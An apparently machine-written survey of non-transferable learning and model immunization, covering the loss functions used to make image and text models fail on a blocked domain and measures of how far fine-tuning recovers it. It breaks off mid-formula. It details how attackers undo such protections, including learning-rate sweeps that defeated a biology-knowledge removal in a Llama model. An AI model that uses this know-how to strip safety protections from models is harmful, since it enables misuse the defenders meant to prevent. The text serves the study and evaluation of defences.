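# Recovering a Blocked Task by Extended Fine-Tuning of Domain-Separated Models

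## What domain separation protects and how recovery is measured

A domain-separated model is a neural network designed to perform well on one kind of data, the source domain, and badly on another, the target domain. Developers build such models to stop customers from using a model licensed for one purpose for another, or to keep a published model out of weapons work or surveillance. Researchers call the idea non-transferable learning, applicability authorization, non-fine-tunable learning or model immunization. A recurring problem is that anyone who receives the model can train it further, which often restores the blocked ability. How much of the ability returns, and how much effort that takes, varies a great deal with the design and the attacker.

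*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests a case in which the owner of an image model releases it for civilian pictures and wants it to fail on military ones. The model was a ResNet-18, a standard and fairly small image network. The source domain was ImageNette, a collection of everyday photographs, and the target domain was a public set of military vehicles. Before protection, a small classifier trained on top of the network reached 96.59% accuracy on the civilian pictures and 60.55% on the military ones. The researchers then altered a small share of the network's weights with their method, EncoderLock, and repeated the test. Accuracy fell to 94.17% on the civilian pictures and 11.48% on the military ones. The change also made it harder to tell firearms apart, a task nobody had prohibited, while accuracy on ordinary vehicles and animals dropped only a little.

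### Encoder, output head and two ways of retraining

An image classifier of this sort has two parts. The encoder $f_\theta$ turns an image $x$ into a vector of features, typically a few hundred numbers. The output head $h_w$ turns those features into one score per class, so the full prediction is $h_w(f_\theta(x))$. In the simplest case, the head is a single matrix. The weights $\theta$ and $w$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A ResNet-18 has about 11.4 million of them, nearly all in the encoder.

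Training lowers a loss $L$, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A gradient step takes a batch of labelled examples, computes the direction in which $L$ falls fastest, and moves the weights a short distance that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the move. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, which usually takes many steps.

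An attacker can try to recover the military classifier in two main ways. Probing freezes the encoder $\theta$ and trains only the head $w$. It takes little computation and works even for a user who receives only feature vectors, not the weights. Full fine-tuning trains $\theta$ as well. It requires the weights and more computation per step, but layers that train together can adapt to one another, as Deng, Pang and colleagues note in *SOPHON* (2024), and the result is usually more accurate. The attacker must also choose whether to start from the old head or a random one. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) combines these two choices into four standard attacks for NTLBench, its benchmark of domain-separated image models.

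A head trained on a frozen encoder can use only the encoder's features, so the defender has some chance of leaving too little in them for the blocked task. Full fine-tuning can overwrite anything the defender did to the encoder, and the defender can at best hope that this takes a long time.

### The attacker and the defender

The defender acts once, before release, and has no access to the model after someone has released or stolen it. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a post from a research group with roots in the AI Safety Camp programme, makes this assumption but calls it a strong one. Ding and colleagues assume the same for their encoder. The owner cannot inspect the user's data and does not know what head the user will train or how. What the owner knows about the target domain may also range from a labelled dataset to just a phrase such as "military vehicles".

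Attackers in the military-vehicle case can only query the encoder, while those in most of the other work have the weights. The term "black box" has two meanings in this literature. Ding and colleagues use it for an encoder whose internals the user cannot see. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a paid fine-tuning service that the defender runs. Such a service is much easier to defend, because the defender can filter the training data and monitor the resulting model, and it falls outside the threat model here.

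The attacker also has some labelled target data. Ding and colleagues and the NTLBench team both use 10% of the training set as the standard amount, and Ding and colleagues also try the whole set. Hong and colleagues call labelled target data a strong assumption that may not always hold, since many real attackers would have only unlabelled pictures. That is a fair point about who is likely to attack, but testing a defence against an attacker with labelled data is more informative.

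Researchers agree less about attackers who could do without the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues exclude anyone with the compute to train a language model from scratch, and leave that problem to the regulation of computing power. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes them too, along with attackers who can distill the model, that is, train a new one to imitate its outputs. These exclusions are reasonable for large language models but make little sense for a classifier of handwritten digits, which anyone can train on a desktop machine. The image literature instead uses training from scratch as the baseline.

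Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also distinguish a safety regime, in which there is no adversary and resistance to retraining guards against accidental misuse, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. An attacker who has labelled data and can run many gradient steps belongs to the security regime, so a result from the safety regime may not carry over.

### Making recovery impossible or making it expensive

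Training-time domain authorization is the general name for what the defender wants. Write $L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_t)$ for the loss on target data after the attacker has taken $t$ gradient steps, starting at the released weights $\theta_0$. The defender picks a threshold $\tau$ in advance and looks for a $\theta_0$ such that

$$L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_t) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } t \le B,$$

where $B$ is the number of steps the attacker can afford. A high loss means poor performance, so this amounts to a cap on target accuracy that has to hold throughout the attacker's training. The post on training-time domain authorization describes the aim as making such training "impossible, hard, or expensive", and those are rather different things to promise.

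*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines strong and weak resistance for language models, using a maximum acceptable harmfulness score as the threshold. Under strong resistance, the model never crosses the threshold, regardless of the number of steps. Under weak resistance, it does cross, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The definition carries over to image classifiers with target accuracy in place of harmfulness.

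Strong resistance, where no amount of fine-tuning recovers the blocked task, seems implausible when the attacker holds ordinary weights. The attacker can replace them with random numbers and train from there, so any task that can be learned through training can be recovered with enough data and compute. Experiments cannot establish strong resistance either, because every training run is finite. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues mention cryptographic schemes that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights as one possible route. Defences that work through training aim for weaker resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) concludes that BECON, a recent defence for language models, "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". How much a delay helps against a determined attacker is disputed.

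Resistance alone is easy to get, because a ruined network resists everything. The immunization framework therefore has three further conditions:

- **Stability.** The protected model should perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. CUTI-domain, an earlier method for image classifiers, did badly here when Ding and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits against coloured backgrounds: source accuracy fell from 94.2% to 66.6%.
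- **Generalization.** The defender will not have the attacker's exact examples, so a defence built on one sample of toxic text should hold against another. A harder version asks whether it also holds against a neighbouring domain, such as harmful question answering.
- **Trainability.** Harmless fine-tuning should still work, in about the same number of steps as before. This one is optional, but without it people with innocent purposes would have a reason to strip the defence out.

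The choice of threshold matters as much as the conditions. Under the strict threshold set by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, the attacked model may be no more harmful than the safety-trained model was before the attack. Under their lax threshold, it only has to be less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack. They do not regard meeting the lax threshold as a real defence, but keep it as an interim research goal for difficult datasets.

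### What counts as a high budget

The attack budget consists of gradient steps, labelled examples, compute and search. Gradient steps are the easiest to count. Labelled examples matter separately because thousands of steps over the same hundred pictures soon stop helping. Compute also matters separately because a step on a small head with stored features takes almost no compute, while a step through a large network takes a lot, so attacks with equal step counts can use very different amounts. Search is the number of times the attacker can start over with a different learning rate, optimizer or initialization and keep the best run.

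Testers can easily omit a search over training settings, which can reverse the result. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after various treatments meant to remove or lock away hazardous biology knowledge. With one treatment, TAR, 510 steps at the lowest learning rate in their sweep raised the score on a biology test only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At each of the four higher rates, the score passed 60% after between 66 and 126 steps on average. A tester who had tried only the lowest rate would have reported a strong defence. This is why Rosati, Wehner and colleagues recommend sweeping the learning rate from a value too low for any learning up to one high enough to ruin the model, with as many examples and epochs as possible. They also recommend attacks designed by someone who knows the defence.

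Many published tests fall well short of that. The original goal of non-transferable learning covers an attacker who does no fine-tuning; Deng and colleagues point out that it is the special case of their own goal in which the attacker's fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged. Hong and colleagues found that most methods in their survey had never been tested against fine-tuning on target data. Their own benchmark allows up to 50 epochs on 10% of the training set. Fifty such epochs process only as many examples as five epochs on the full set, while the protected models were trained for up to 50 full epochs.

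The compute needed to build the model marks the other end of the scale. Ding and colleagues also tested a vision transformer released by Facebook, whose original training took about 2.6 days on 16 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. An attacker who retrains it for ten GPU-hours uses far more compute than a few epochs of probing would take, but only about 1% of what the original training took. A high budget therefore lies between a few epochs of probing and the compute used for the original training. The attacker trains until target accuracy stops rising and tries a range of settings, but still uses much less compute than building a comparable model would take.

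### Three measures of recovery and cost

Suppose an unprotected model scores 80% on the target domain, the protected one scores 10%, and an attack lifts the protected one to 66%. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost accuracy that has come back:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{protected}}}{A_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{protected}}} = \frac{66 - 10}{80 - 10} = 0.8.$$

Zero means the attack achieved nothing, and one means the defence might as well not have been there.

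The weak point of the formula is the unprotected reference. In NTLBench, an ordinary model trained on only one of two similar image collections, CIFAR and STL, scores 65.7% on the other. The recovery fractions below use that figure as $A_{\text{unprotected}}$ and, for each defence, the result of the most damaging of the four attacks.

| Defence | Target accuracy before attack (%) | Target accuracy after attack (%) | Recovery fraction |
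|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 37.8 | 0.50 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 15.9 | 0.09 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 53.3 | 0.78 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 72.9 | 1.18 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 58.4 | 0.87 |

The 118% recovery is an artefact of an unequal comparison. The attacked SOPHON model had trained on labelled target pictures and the reference model had not, so the figure includes ordinary learning as well as the undoing of the defence. Giving the unprotected model the same data, steps and search would correct this. Its accuracy would presumably rise, which would lower all five recovery fractions. Ding and colleagues do match the two sides. They train a new head on both the original encoder and the protected one, which gives 60.55% and 11.48% respectively for the military pictures, and they report the relative drop of 81%.

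I am also somewhat suspicious of the very low figure for CUTI-domain. In that run, source accuracy fell from 85.1% to 13.3%, so the network was close to guessing on both domains. That looks to me more like a failed training run than a locked representation, and another setting might have given a different result.

Ding and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same method on digits. A new head reached 90.6% on the target domain, compared with 94.7% with the unprotected encoder.

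The second measure is the gain over the from-scratch baseline, $A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{scratch}}$. The baseline network starts from random weights and gets the same target data and budget. Deng and colleagues treat training from scratch as the attacker's worst case, since an attacker who does worse with the protected model can discard it and train from scratch. They call a result between the baseline and a fine-tuned unprotected model a partial success for the attacker. Ding and colleagues consider an encoder secure if probing it gives no better target accuracy than training from scratch and protection lowers source-domain performance by less than 2%. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) similarly requires that fitting a linear head by gradient descent be harder on the immunized features than on the raw input.

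This measure shows that domain separation can protect only the advantage of starting from a trained model. Anyone with enough labelled data can still train a model to do the target task.

The third measure is the step ratio, which is the number of gradient steps the protected model needs to reach a target accuracy divided by the number the unprotected model needs. Both models need well-tuned training settings, or the ratio reflects a poor learning rate. The ratio also depends on the target accuracy, and it has no finite value if the protected model never reaches that target.

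Two invented results show how far the measures can diverge. In both, the unprotected model reaches 80% and the protected one starts at 10%.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy after attack | 66% | 31%, then no further rise |
| From-scratch baseline | 65% | 15% |
| Steps to that accuracy, protected and unprotected | 2,000 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Recovery fraction | 0.8 | 0.3 |
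| Gain over from-scratch baseline | 1 point | 16 points |
| Step ratio | 20 | 1 |

In result A, the protection fails by recovery fraction but succeeds by the other two measures. The attacker recovers most of the accuracy, but this takes twenty times as long, and they could have done nearly as well without the model. In result B, most of the accuracy stays lost, but the attacker immediately gains a real advantage over starting from scratch. Measuring the step ratio at 66% would lead to a different conclusion about B, because the protected model never reaches that level.

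Which result is better depends on what the defender wants to prevent. Result A is acceptable to a company that wants to protect its investment in the encoder, since the encoder contributed almost nothing to the attacker's classifier, but not to an owner who is worried about the attacker having a military classifier at all, since the attacker now has one that is right two times out of three.

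## How training separates the two domains

Ordinary training lowers the loss on source data, and the resulting ability often transfers to similar data. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits pasted over varied backgrounds, and it classified 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly. They then trained it again with an extra term in the loss. Accuracy on the plain digits fell to 11.7%, close to guessing among ten classes, while source accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

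This was the first method to carry the name non-transferable learning (NTL), and most of the work up to 2024 follows the same outline. In the general form that Hong and colleagues give in their survey, the defender minimizes

$$L_S(\theta, w) - \lambda\, L_T(\theta, w),$$

where $L_S$ is the average loss on source examples, $L_T$ is the average loss on target examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the target gets. Because of the minus sign, each gradient step moves the encoder weights $\theta$ and the head weights $w$ towards lower source loss and higher target loss.

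As it stands, this objective has no lower bound. If a classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct class, the usual loss is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Lowering $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the target loss by 6.9, although the prediction was already wrong. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a source loss of 2.3. With $\lambda = 1$, this pointless change could therefore lower the objective more than learning the source task would.

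### The NTL loss

Wang, Xu and colleagues put a cap $\beta$ on the target term. Their first version of the loss was

$$L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_T),$$

with a scaling factor $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a cap of 1.0. They did not stop there, because they expected this loss to change mainly the head. The encoder could go on producing similar features for both domains, and a few labelled target examples would then be enough to repair the head. Their final loss multiplies the target loss by a measure of how far apart the features lie:

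$$L_{\text{NTL}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot L_T \cdot L_{\text{dis}}), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \min(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}).$$

The second pair of constants, $\alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 1.0$, scales and caps the distance.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Write $z = f_\theta(x)$ for the features of an input, and let $k(z, z') = e^{-\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}$ be a similarity score, which equals 1 for identical feature vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. Then

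$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{z, z' \sim S}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim S,\, z' \sim T}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z, z' \sim T}[k(z,z')].$$

The first and last terms are the average similarity of two examples from the same domain, and the middle term is the average similarity of a source example and a target example. If the two clouds of features coincide, all three averages are equal and the sum is zero. If each cloud is a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, the sum approaches $1 - 0 + 1 = 2$, its largest possible value. (Strictly speaking, this formula gives the square of the discrepancy, but the NTL literature uses the shorter name.)

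The gradient shows how the parts work together. Below both caps it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{NTL}} = \nabla L_S - \alpha\,(L_{\text{dis}} \nabla L_T + L_T \nabla L_{\text{dis}}).$$

The head does not affect $L_{\text{dis}}$, so only the encoder can push the features apart. When the features of the two domains coincide, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is zero, and because the two quantities are multiplied, wrong predictions on the target no longer lower the loss.

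Once $\alpha \cdot L_T \cdot L_{\text{dis}}$ reaches $\beta$, the capped term is constant and its gradient is zero. Only $\nabla L_S$ remains, so the next step is ordinary source training. If that step brings the product back below the cap, the other gradient terms return. The target loss should therefore stay near the cap while the source task keeps improving. Wang, Xu and colleagues say they use both caps because the target loss or the distance could otherwise dominate the objective and disturb convergence.

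The caps are rather loose at the published settings. With a single similarity function, MMD cannot exceed 2, so $\alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}$ cannot exceed 0.2 and the cap of 1.0 on the distance never takes effect. The code uses five similarity functions of different widths, and if it adds them, the product can just reach 1.0. The main cap then takes effect only when $L_T$ is at least 10, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000 for the correct class. The exact constants do not seem to matter much when the target is known. A model trained on the MNIST digit collection had an accuracy of 14.2% to 14.5% on the USPS digit collection for values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.5.

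Wang, Xu and colleagues justify the design with information theory. Let $n$ be a label for the domain, $y$ the class, and $I(a;b)$ the mutual information, a measure of how much $a$ reveals about $b$. They show that

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(z;y \mid n).$$

Most methods for learning robust features are designed to make $I(z;n)$ small so that the same head works across domains, whereas NTL is designed to make it large. Worse predictions on the target reduce $I(z;y \mid n)$, which raises the upper limit on $I(z;n)$. A higher limit does not guarantee that $I(z;n)$ rises, which is a second reason for the MMD term. The paper proves that increasing the MMD increases $I(z;n)$, but only for feature clouds symmetric around their centres. On MNIST, estimates of $I(z;n)$ from a separate classifier also rose during training.

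### Separation without target labels

The NTL loss needs labelled target data, since $L_T$ compares predictions with correct answers. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, dropped $L_T$ and kept only the separation. Their method, UNTL, minimizes

$$L_{\text{UNTL}} = L_S + \mu L_{\text{DC}} - \lambda \min(c,\ \text{MMD}),$$

where $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are weights and $c$ is a cap. The new term $L_{\text{DC}}$ comes from a domain classifier, a small network $g$ that takes the features and estimates the probability that the input came from the target domain:

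$$L_{\text{DC}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim S}[\log(1 - g(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim T}[\log g(z)].$$

Computing this loss requires only knowing which collection each text came from. The encoder and the domain classifier both train to lower it, so the encoder learns features that make the domain easy to recognize. Zeng and Lu adapted the idea from domain-adversarial training, which aims to improve transfer by training the encoder to make the domain hard to recognize. They added the classifier because MMD measures an average distance and can leave the boundary between the two domains' features unclear.

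UNTL was tested on MultiNLI, a three-way classification task on pairs of sentences, with five genres, such as fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations, as the domains. When BERT, a pretrained language model, was trained normally on one genre (the source), its accuracy on the others ranged from 71.6% to 80.4%. With UNTL, that range fell to 32.6% to 40.0%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, while accuracy on the source genre fell by about one percentage point on average. The original NTL loss, which uses target labels, did about equally well.

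The full method averaged 77.4% accuracy on the source and 35.3% on the target. Removing the MMD term raised target accuracy to 43.1%. Removing the domain classifier left target accuracy nearly unchanged at 35.5% but lowered source accuracy to 74.0%. In this experiment, MMD did more to block the target, and the domain classifier mainly protected the source.

The UNTL loss does not train the model to give wrong answers on the target. The head learns only from source features, so its output for features far from them is an unintended result of training. Zeng and Lu report that in practice the model tends to give every target input the same label. They acknowledge that accuracy could then be high on a target dataset where most examples have that label. The near-chance scores on MultiNLI are partly due to its balanced classes.

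The second contribution is a key that restores access. One version is an adapter, a module of 99,000 parameters (less than 0.1% of the model's size) that alters the input before it reaches the encoder. The adapter raised average target accuracy from 36.1% to 74.4%, compared with about 75% for ordinary training. The owner trains the adapter together with the model, so this result doesn't measure what an outsider could do. It does show that a model can fail on the target and still contain nearly everything it needs for the task.

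### Losses that act on predictions

Another group of methods bases the loss on the model's predictions alone, not on the distance between features. In *Model Barrier*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that MMD ignores classes. It compares the overall distributions of source and target features, so it can grow while the target classes stay as distinct from one another as before. Their method, CUTI-domain, increases the divergence between the model's predictions and the true target labels, using a loss that alternates between epochs.

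CUTI-domain still maximizes a quantity, with the convergence problems that this can bring. Two other methods in the survey by Hong and colleagues avoid them by giving the target data a substitute answer, which the model then learns in the ordinary way:

- **DSO** replaces each label with the next one in the list. A picture of class 3 gets the label 4, and training lowers the loss on these false labels.
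- **H-NTL** first trains a model that splits an image into content, which determines its class, and style, such as texture or colouring. It then trains the network to base its source predictions on content and its target predictions on style. Since style is roughly independent of class, the target predictions should be nearly useless.

Both losses have a lowest value, so they need no cap, and Hong and colleagues find that methods of this type converge better.

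Low target accuracy means different things for DSO and H-NTL. A DSO model that learned its false labels perfectly would score zero on the target, which requires recognizing every class correctly. An ideal H-NTL model's predictions would carry almost no information about the class. Neither loss directly constrains the features, although the gradient does pass through the encoder and change it. Wang, Xu and colleagues added MMD to address this weakness. But MMD has the weakness that Wang, Wang and colleagues point out, so neither family of losses directly removes the target data's class structure from the encoder.

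### Training when the target is unknown

A defender may know only the model's intended domain and want the model to fail on everything else. In this source-only setting, the defender alters source data to create artificial target data, then applies one of the losses above.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They first train the generator to produce images that resemble source images of any requested class. They then freeze the discriminator and train the generator to increase the MMD between real and generated images, up to a set distance. A classification loss keeps the class recognizable, because images that drifted too far would not help the model learn about realistic target data. They repeat this for five distances and four directions, varying the direction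 by freezing different parts of the generator. This produces a set of artificial domains around the source.

Other methods use simpler alterations. H-NTL blurs, sharpens or solarizes the source images, CUTI-domain adds images with random styles, and DSO searches for the small changes to the source distribution that make its loss worst.

Artificial targets work less consistently than real ones. For the model trained on digits over varied backgrounds, source-only training lowered accuracy on plain digits to 14.7%, close to the 11.7% reached with a known target. For a model trained on synthetic digits, it lowered accuracy on plain digits from 60.4% to only 39.2%, compared with 10.7% with a known target. The results also depend more on the constants. On VisDA, a collection of object images, average accuracy outside the source ranged from 14.4% to 28.4% across values of $\alpha$, compared with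 8.7% to 11.3% when the target was known. Both problems would be expected if the real target lies in a direction that the artificial data did not cover.

Source-only training blocks harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues use this as a form of licensing. They add a faint pattern of pixels to the source images and use these marked images as the source domain, with unmarked and generated images as the target. On MNIST, the model classified 98.5% of marked digits correctly, but only 11.6% of the same digits without the mark. The marked and unmarked digits differ only in the pattern, so the source domain need not be a natural category.

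### What the domain-adaptation bound guarantees

For the theory behind feature separation, Zeng and Lu turn to a theorem that Shai Ben-David and co-authors published in 2010. Fix the encoder and consider a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible heads, for example all linear ones. For every head $h$ in the family,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + C.$$

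Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the head's error rates on the two domains. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two heads can differ across the domains. It is large if some pair of heads agrees on nearly all source examples and disagrees on nearly all target examples. $C$ is the smallest combined error, $\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')$, that any single head $h'$ in the family achieves.

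Suppose the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and $C$ is 3%. The target error is then at most 18%, so the owner of an ordinary model can expect it to transfer without retraining. Separation raises the divergence, and half of it can reach 100%. The bound then exceeds 100%, and since no error rate can be higher than that, it no longer guarantees transfer.

A model can have low target error even when no bound guarantees it. In a simple example, each feature vector has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, in both domains. The second is 0 for every source example and 10 for every target example. For linear heads, half the divergence is then at its maximum of 100%, yet a head that uses only the first coordinate makes no errors on either domain. Zeng and Lu write only that a looser bound "may lead to a significant increase in target error". Their evidence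 for the increase comes from experiments in which the divergence, approximated with MMD, grew about tenfold and target accuracy fell almost to chance.

The bound is even less informative about an attacker who retrains the head. It limits the target error of a head $h$ in terms of that head's source error, but an attacker with labelled target data can ignore the source and choose a different head by its measured target error. The relevant quantity is then the lowest target error of any head in the family, which can never exceed $C$. Zeng and Lu treat $C$ as a constant, but it depends on the encoder and can change as the encoder trains. Neither MMD nor the domain classifier acts on it directly. In the two-coordinate example, $C$ is zero however far apart the clouds move.

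### Accuracy before any attack

Hong and colleagues reran the main methods under the same conditions for NTLBench. They used VGG-13, an older image network, with 64-by-64-pixel images, and tuned each method's constants. Each cell below gives source accuracy and then target accuracy, in per cent, before any attempt to retrain the model. CUPI-domain is a later extension of CUTI-domain.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | CUPI-domain |
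|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 96.7 / 8.8 |
| CIFAR and STL | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.0 / 11.3 |
| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 84.6 / 8.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 0.8 / 0.3 |

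On the first three datasets, which have ten or twelve classes, every method reduces target accuracy to roughly chance. Source accuracy falls by between 0.2 points (H-NTL on digits) and 4.8 points (NTL on VisDA). The original NTL paper also used these datasets, and the benchmark broadly confirms its results on them.

The methods do much worse on Office-Home and DomainNet, which have many more classes and more varied images. On Office-Home, NTL lowers target accuracy by only 4.5 points, while CUPI-domain removes nearly all of it but also ruins the source task. On DomainNet, NTL reduces source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%. H-NTL preserves the most source accuracy, at 33.3%, which is still a loss of more than a quarter.

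The benchmark's overall score is the average of source accuracy and target error. On DomainNet, an ordinary model scores 67.9, H-NTL 65.6, CUTI-domain 56.0, NTL 53.1 and CUPI-domain 50.3. All four defences score lower than no defence, partly because an ordinary model already misclassifies over 90% of the target images, which leaves little to block. There is also little to block on TerraInc, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, where an ordinary model has 14.9% accuracy on the target. H-NTL lowers this to 14.6% and reduces source accuracy by 5.2 points.

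## Why a retrained output head recovers the target task

Before any attack, the defended models score near chance on the target task because of the output head the defender trained. That head was trained on source features, and separation moves the target features to a region where its predictions are uninformative. An attacker with labelled target data can replace the head with a new one trained on the same target features. Whether this works depends on how far apart the target classes are from one another, which the distance between source and target does not determine.

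### A two-cluster example

Suppose an encoder turns each input into two numbers. Source inputs have features around (−1, 0) for class A and (1, 0) for class B, so the defender's head classifies an input as A if the first coordinate is negative and B if it is positive. Target inputs have features around (5, 9) for class A and (5, 11) for class B. Around each of these points, both coordinates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

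The old head classifies practically every target input as B, because the first coordinate would have to fall ten standard deviations below its average to turn negative. If the two classes are equally common, its accuracy is 50%. A new head that ignores the first coordinate and separates the classes at height 10 is 97.7% accurate if heights are normally distributed within each class, because each class average lies 1.0, or two standard deviations, from that boundary.

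Pushing the target further away does not help the defender. If the encoder puts the target classes at (500, 909) and (500, 911), the cut moves to height 910 and the accuracy is still 97.7%. Mixing the target classes lowers the accuracy. With averages at (5, 9.9) and (5, 10.1) and the same noise, each average lies only 0.2 standard deviations from the best cut, and the best head of any shape is right about 58% of the time.

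MMD, the distance that the NTL loss increases, does not distinguish the good case from the bad one. The table gives its value for the two arrangements above and for a third in which the gap and the noise are both ten times smaller. The source clusters have noise of 0.5 in all three.

| Target class averages | Target noise | MMD | Old head (%) | Best new head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 9) and (5, 11) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 50 | 97.7 |
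| (5, 9.9) and (5, 10.1) | 0.5 | 0.78 | 50 | 57.9 |
| (5, 9.9) and (5, 10.1) | 0.05 | 1.25 | 50 | 97.7 |

The third arrangement has the largest MMD, yet it lets an attacker fully recover the target task. At this distance between the domains, the similarity between a source point and a target point is practically zero, so MMD can grow only if each domain becomes more compact. An encoder can achieve that by blurring the target classes together, as in the second row, or by shrinking the whole target cloud, as in the third, but only blurring protects against recovery.

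### The ceiling on a frozen encoder

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the features of the attacker's labelled target examples and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their classes. A linear head has one weight vector $w_k$ per class (with a constant 1 appended to each $z_i$ so that the head can shift its cut), and the usual loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z_i} - w_{y_i} \cdot z_i \Big].$$

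While the encoder stays frozen, the $z_i$ are constants. The logarithm is then a convex function of the weights and the other term is linear, so the whole loss is convex: it has the shape of a single bowl, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate approaches the lowest possible loss from any starting point. (If some head classifies every training example correctly, the loss can approach zero only as the weights grow without limit, but its accuracy on those examples reaches 100% after finitely many steps.)

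A large step budget therefore takes the attacker to the best head, or very near it, and no further. The ceiling is

$$A^*(\theta) = \max_{w} A(\theta, w),$$

where $A(\theta, w)$ is the target accuracy of head $w$ on encoder $\theta$. It is 97.7% in the first row of the table and 57.9% in the second, after a thousand steps or a million. Strong resistance is therefore possible against an attacker who can only probe.

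The ceiling depends on the type of head, though. Suppose each target class has two clusters at opposite corners of a square, with class A at (5, 9) and (7, 11) and class B at (5, 11) and (7, 9), all with noise of 0.5. The best straight cut is right only about 70% of the time, while a head that can combine two cuts is right about 96% of the time. A defender who has tested linear heads therefore knows the ceiling only for linear heads. The loss for a head with several layers is also not convex, so a single training run may stop below that head's ceiling.

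Full fine-tuning changes $\theta$, and the ceiling changes with it. To see how, suppose the second coordinate in the 58% case comes from two properties of the image:

$$z_2 = 10 + 0.1\,c + 0.5\,u,$$

where $c$ is $-1$ for class A and $+1$ for class B, and $u$ is random variation unrelated to the class. Averages of 9.9 and 10.1 and a noise of 0.5 follow from this formula. No head can separate $c$ from $u$ once the encoder has added them together. But the image still contains both, and an attacker who trains the encoder can raise the weight on $c$ from 0.1 to 1. The class averages move to 9 and 11, and the ceiling goes back to 97.7%. The defence blurred the features without removing anything from the images, so retraining had something to recover. The joint loss over $\theta$ and $w$ is not convex, however, and nothing guarantees that a given run finds this solution.

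### More steps do not replace labels

The ceiling assumes that the attacker finds the best head for the whole target domain. In practice, the attacker finds the best head for a sample, and the two heads can differ greatly when the encoder produces many features.

If the first arrangement is extended to 256 coordinates, 255 of which contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ceiling stays at 97.7% because the best head ignores those 255. An attacker could average the labelled features of each class and assign each new input to the class with the nearest average. Noise in the averages tilts the boundary between the classes, so accuracy is only about 61% with one labelled example per class. It rises to about 83% with ten, 96% with a hundred and 97.6% with a thousand. This rule uses no gradient steps, so the whole shortfall comes from a lack of labels. A head trained by gradient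 descent on the same ten examples per class would eventually fit them perfectly, but further passes over them would add no information about which coordinates are noise.

A theorem by Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, separates the two effects. It concerns the same nearest-average rule on a frozen encoder. For classes $i$ and $j$ with averages a distance $d$ apart, define

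$$\tilde V = \frac{\text{variance of class } i \text{ along the line joining the averages}}{d^2}, \qquad V = \frac{\text{total variance of both classes}}{d^2}.$$

With two classes of equal variance and $m \ge 10$ labelled examples of each, the error is at most

$$4 \tilde V + \left( \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{m}\big(V^2 + \tfrac{V}{4}\big)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{V}{m}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\Theta + 2(m-1)V^2}{m^3}} \right)^{2},$$

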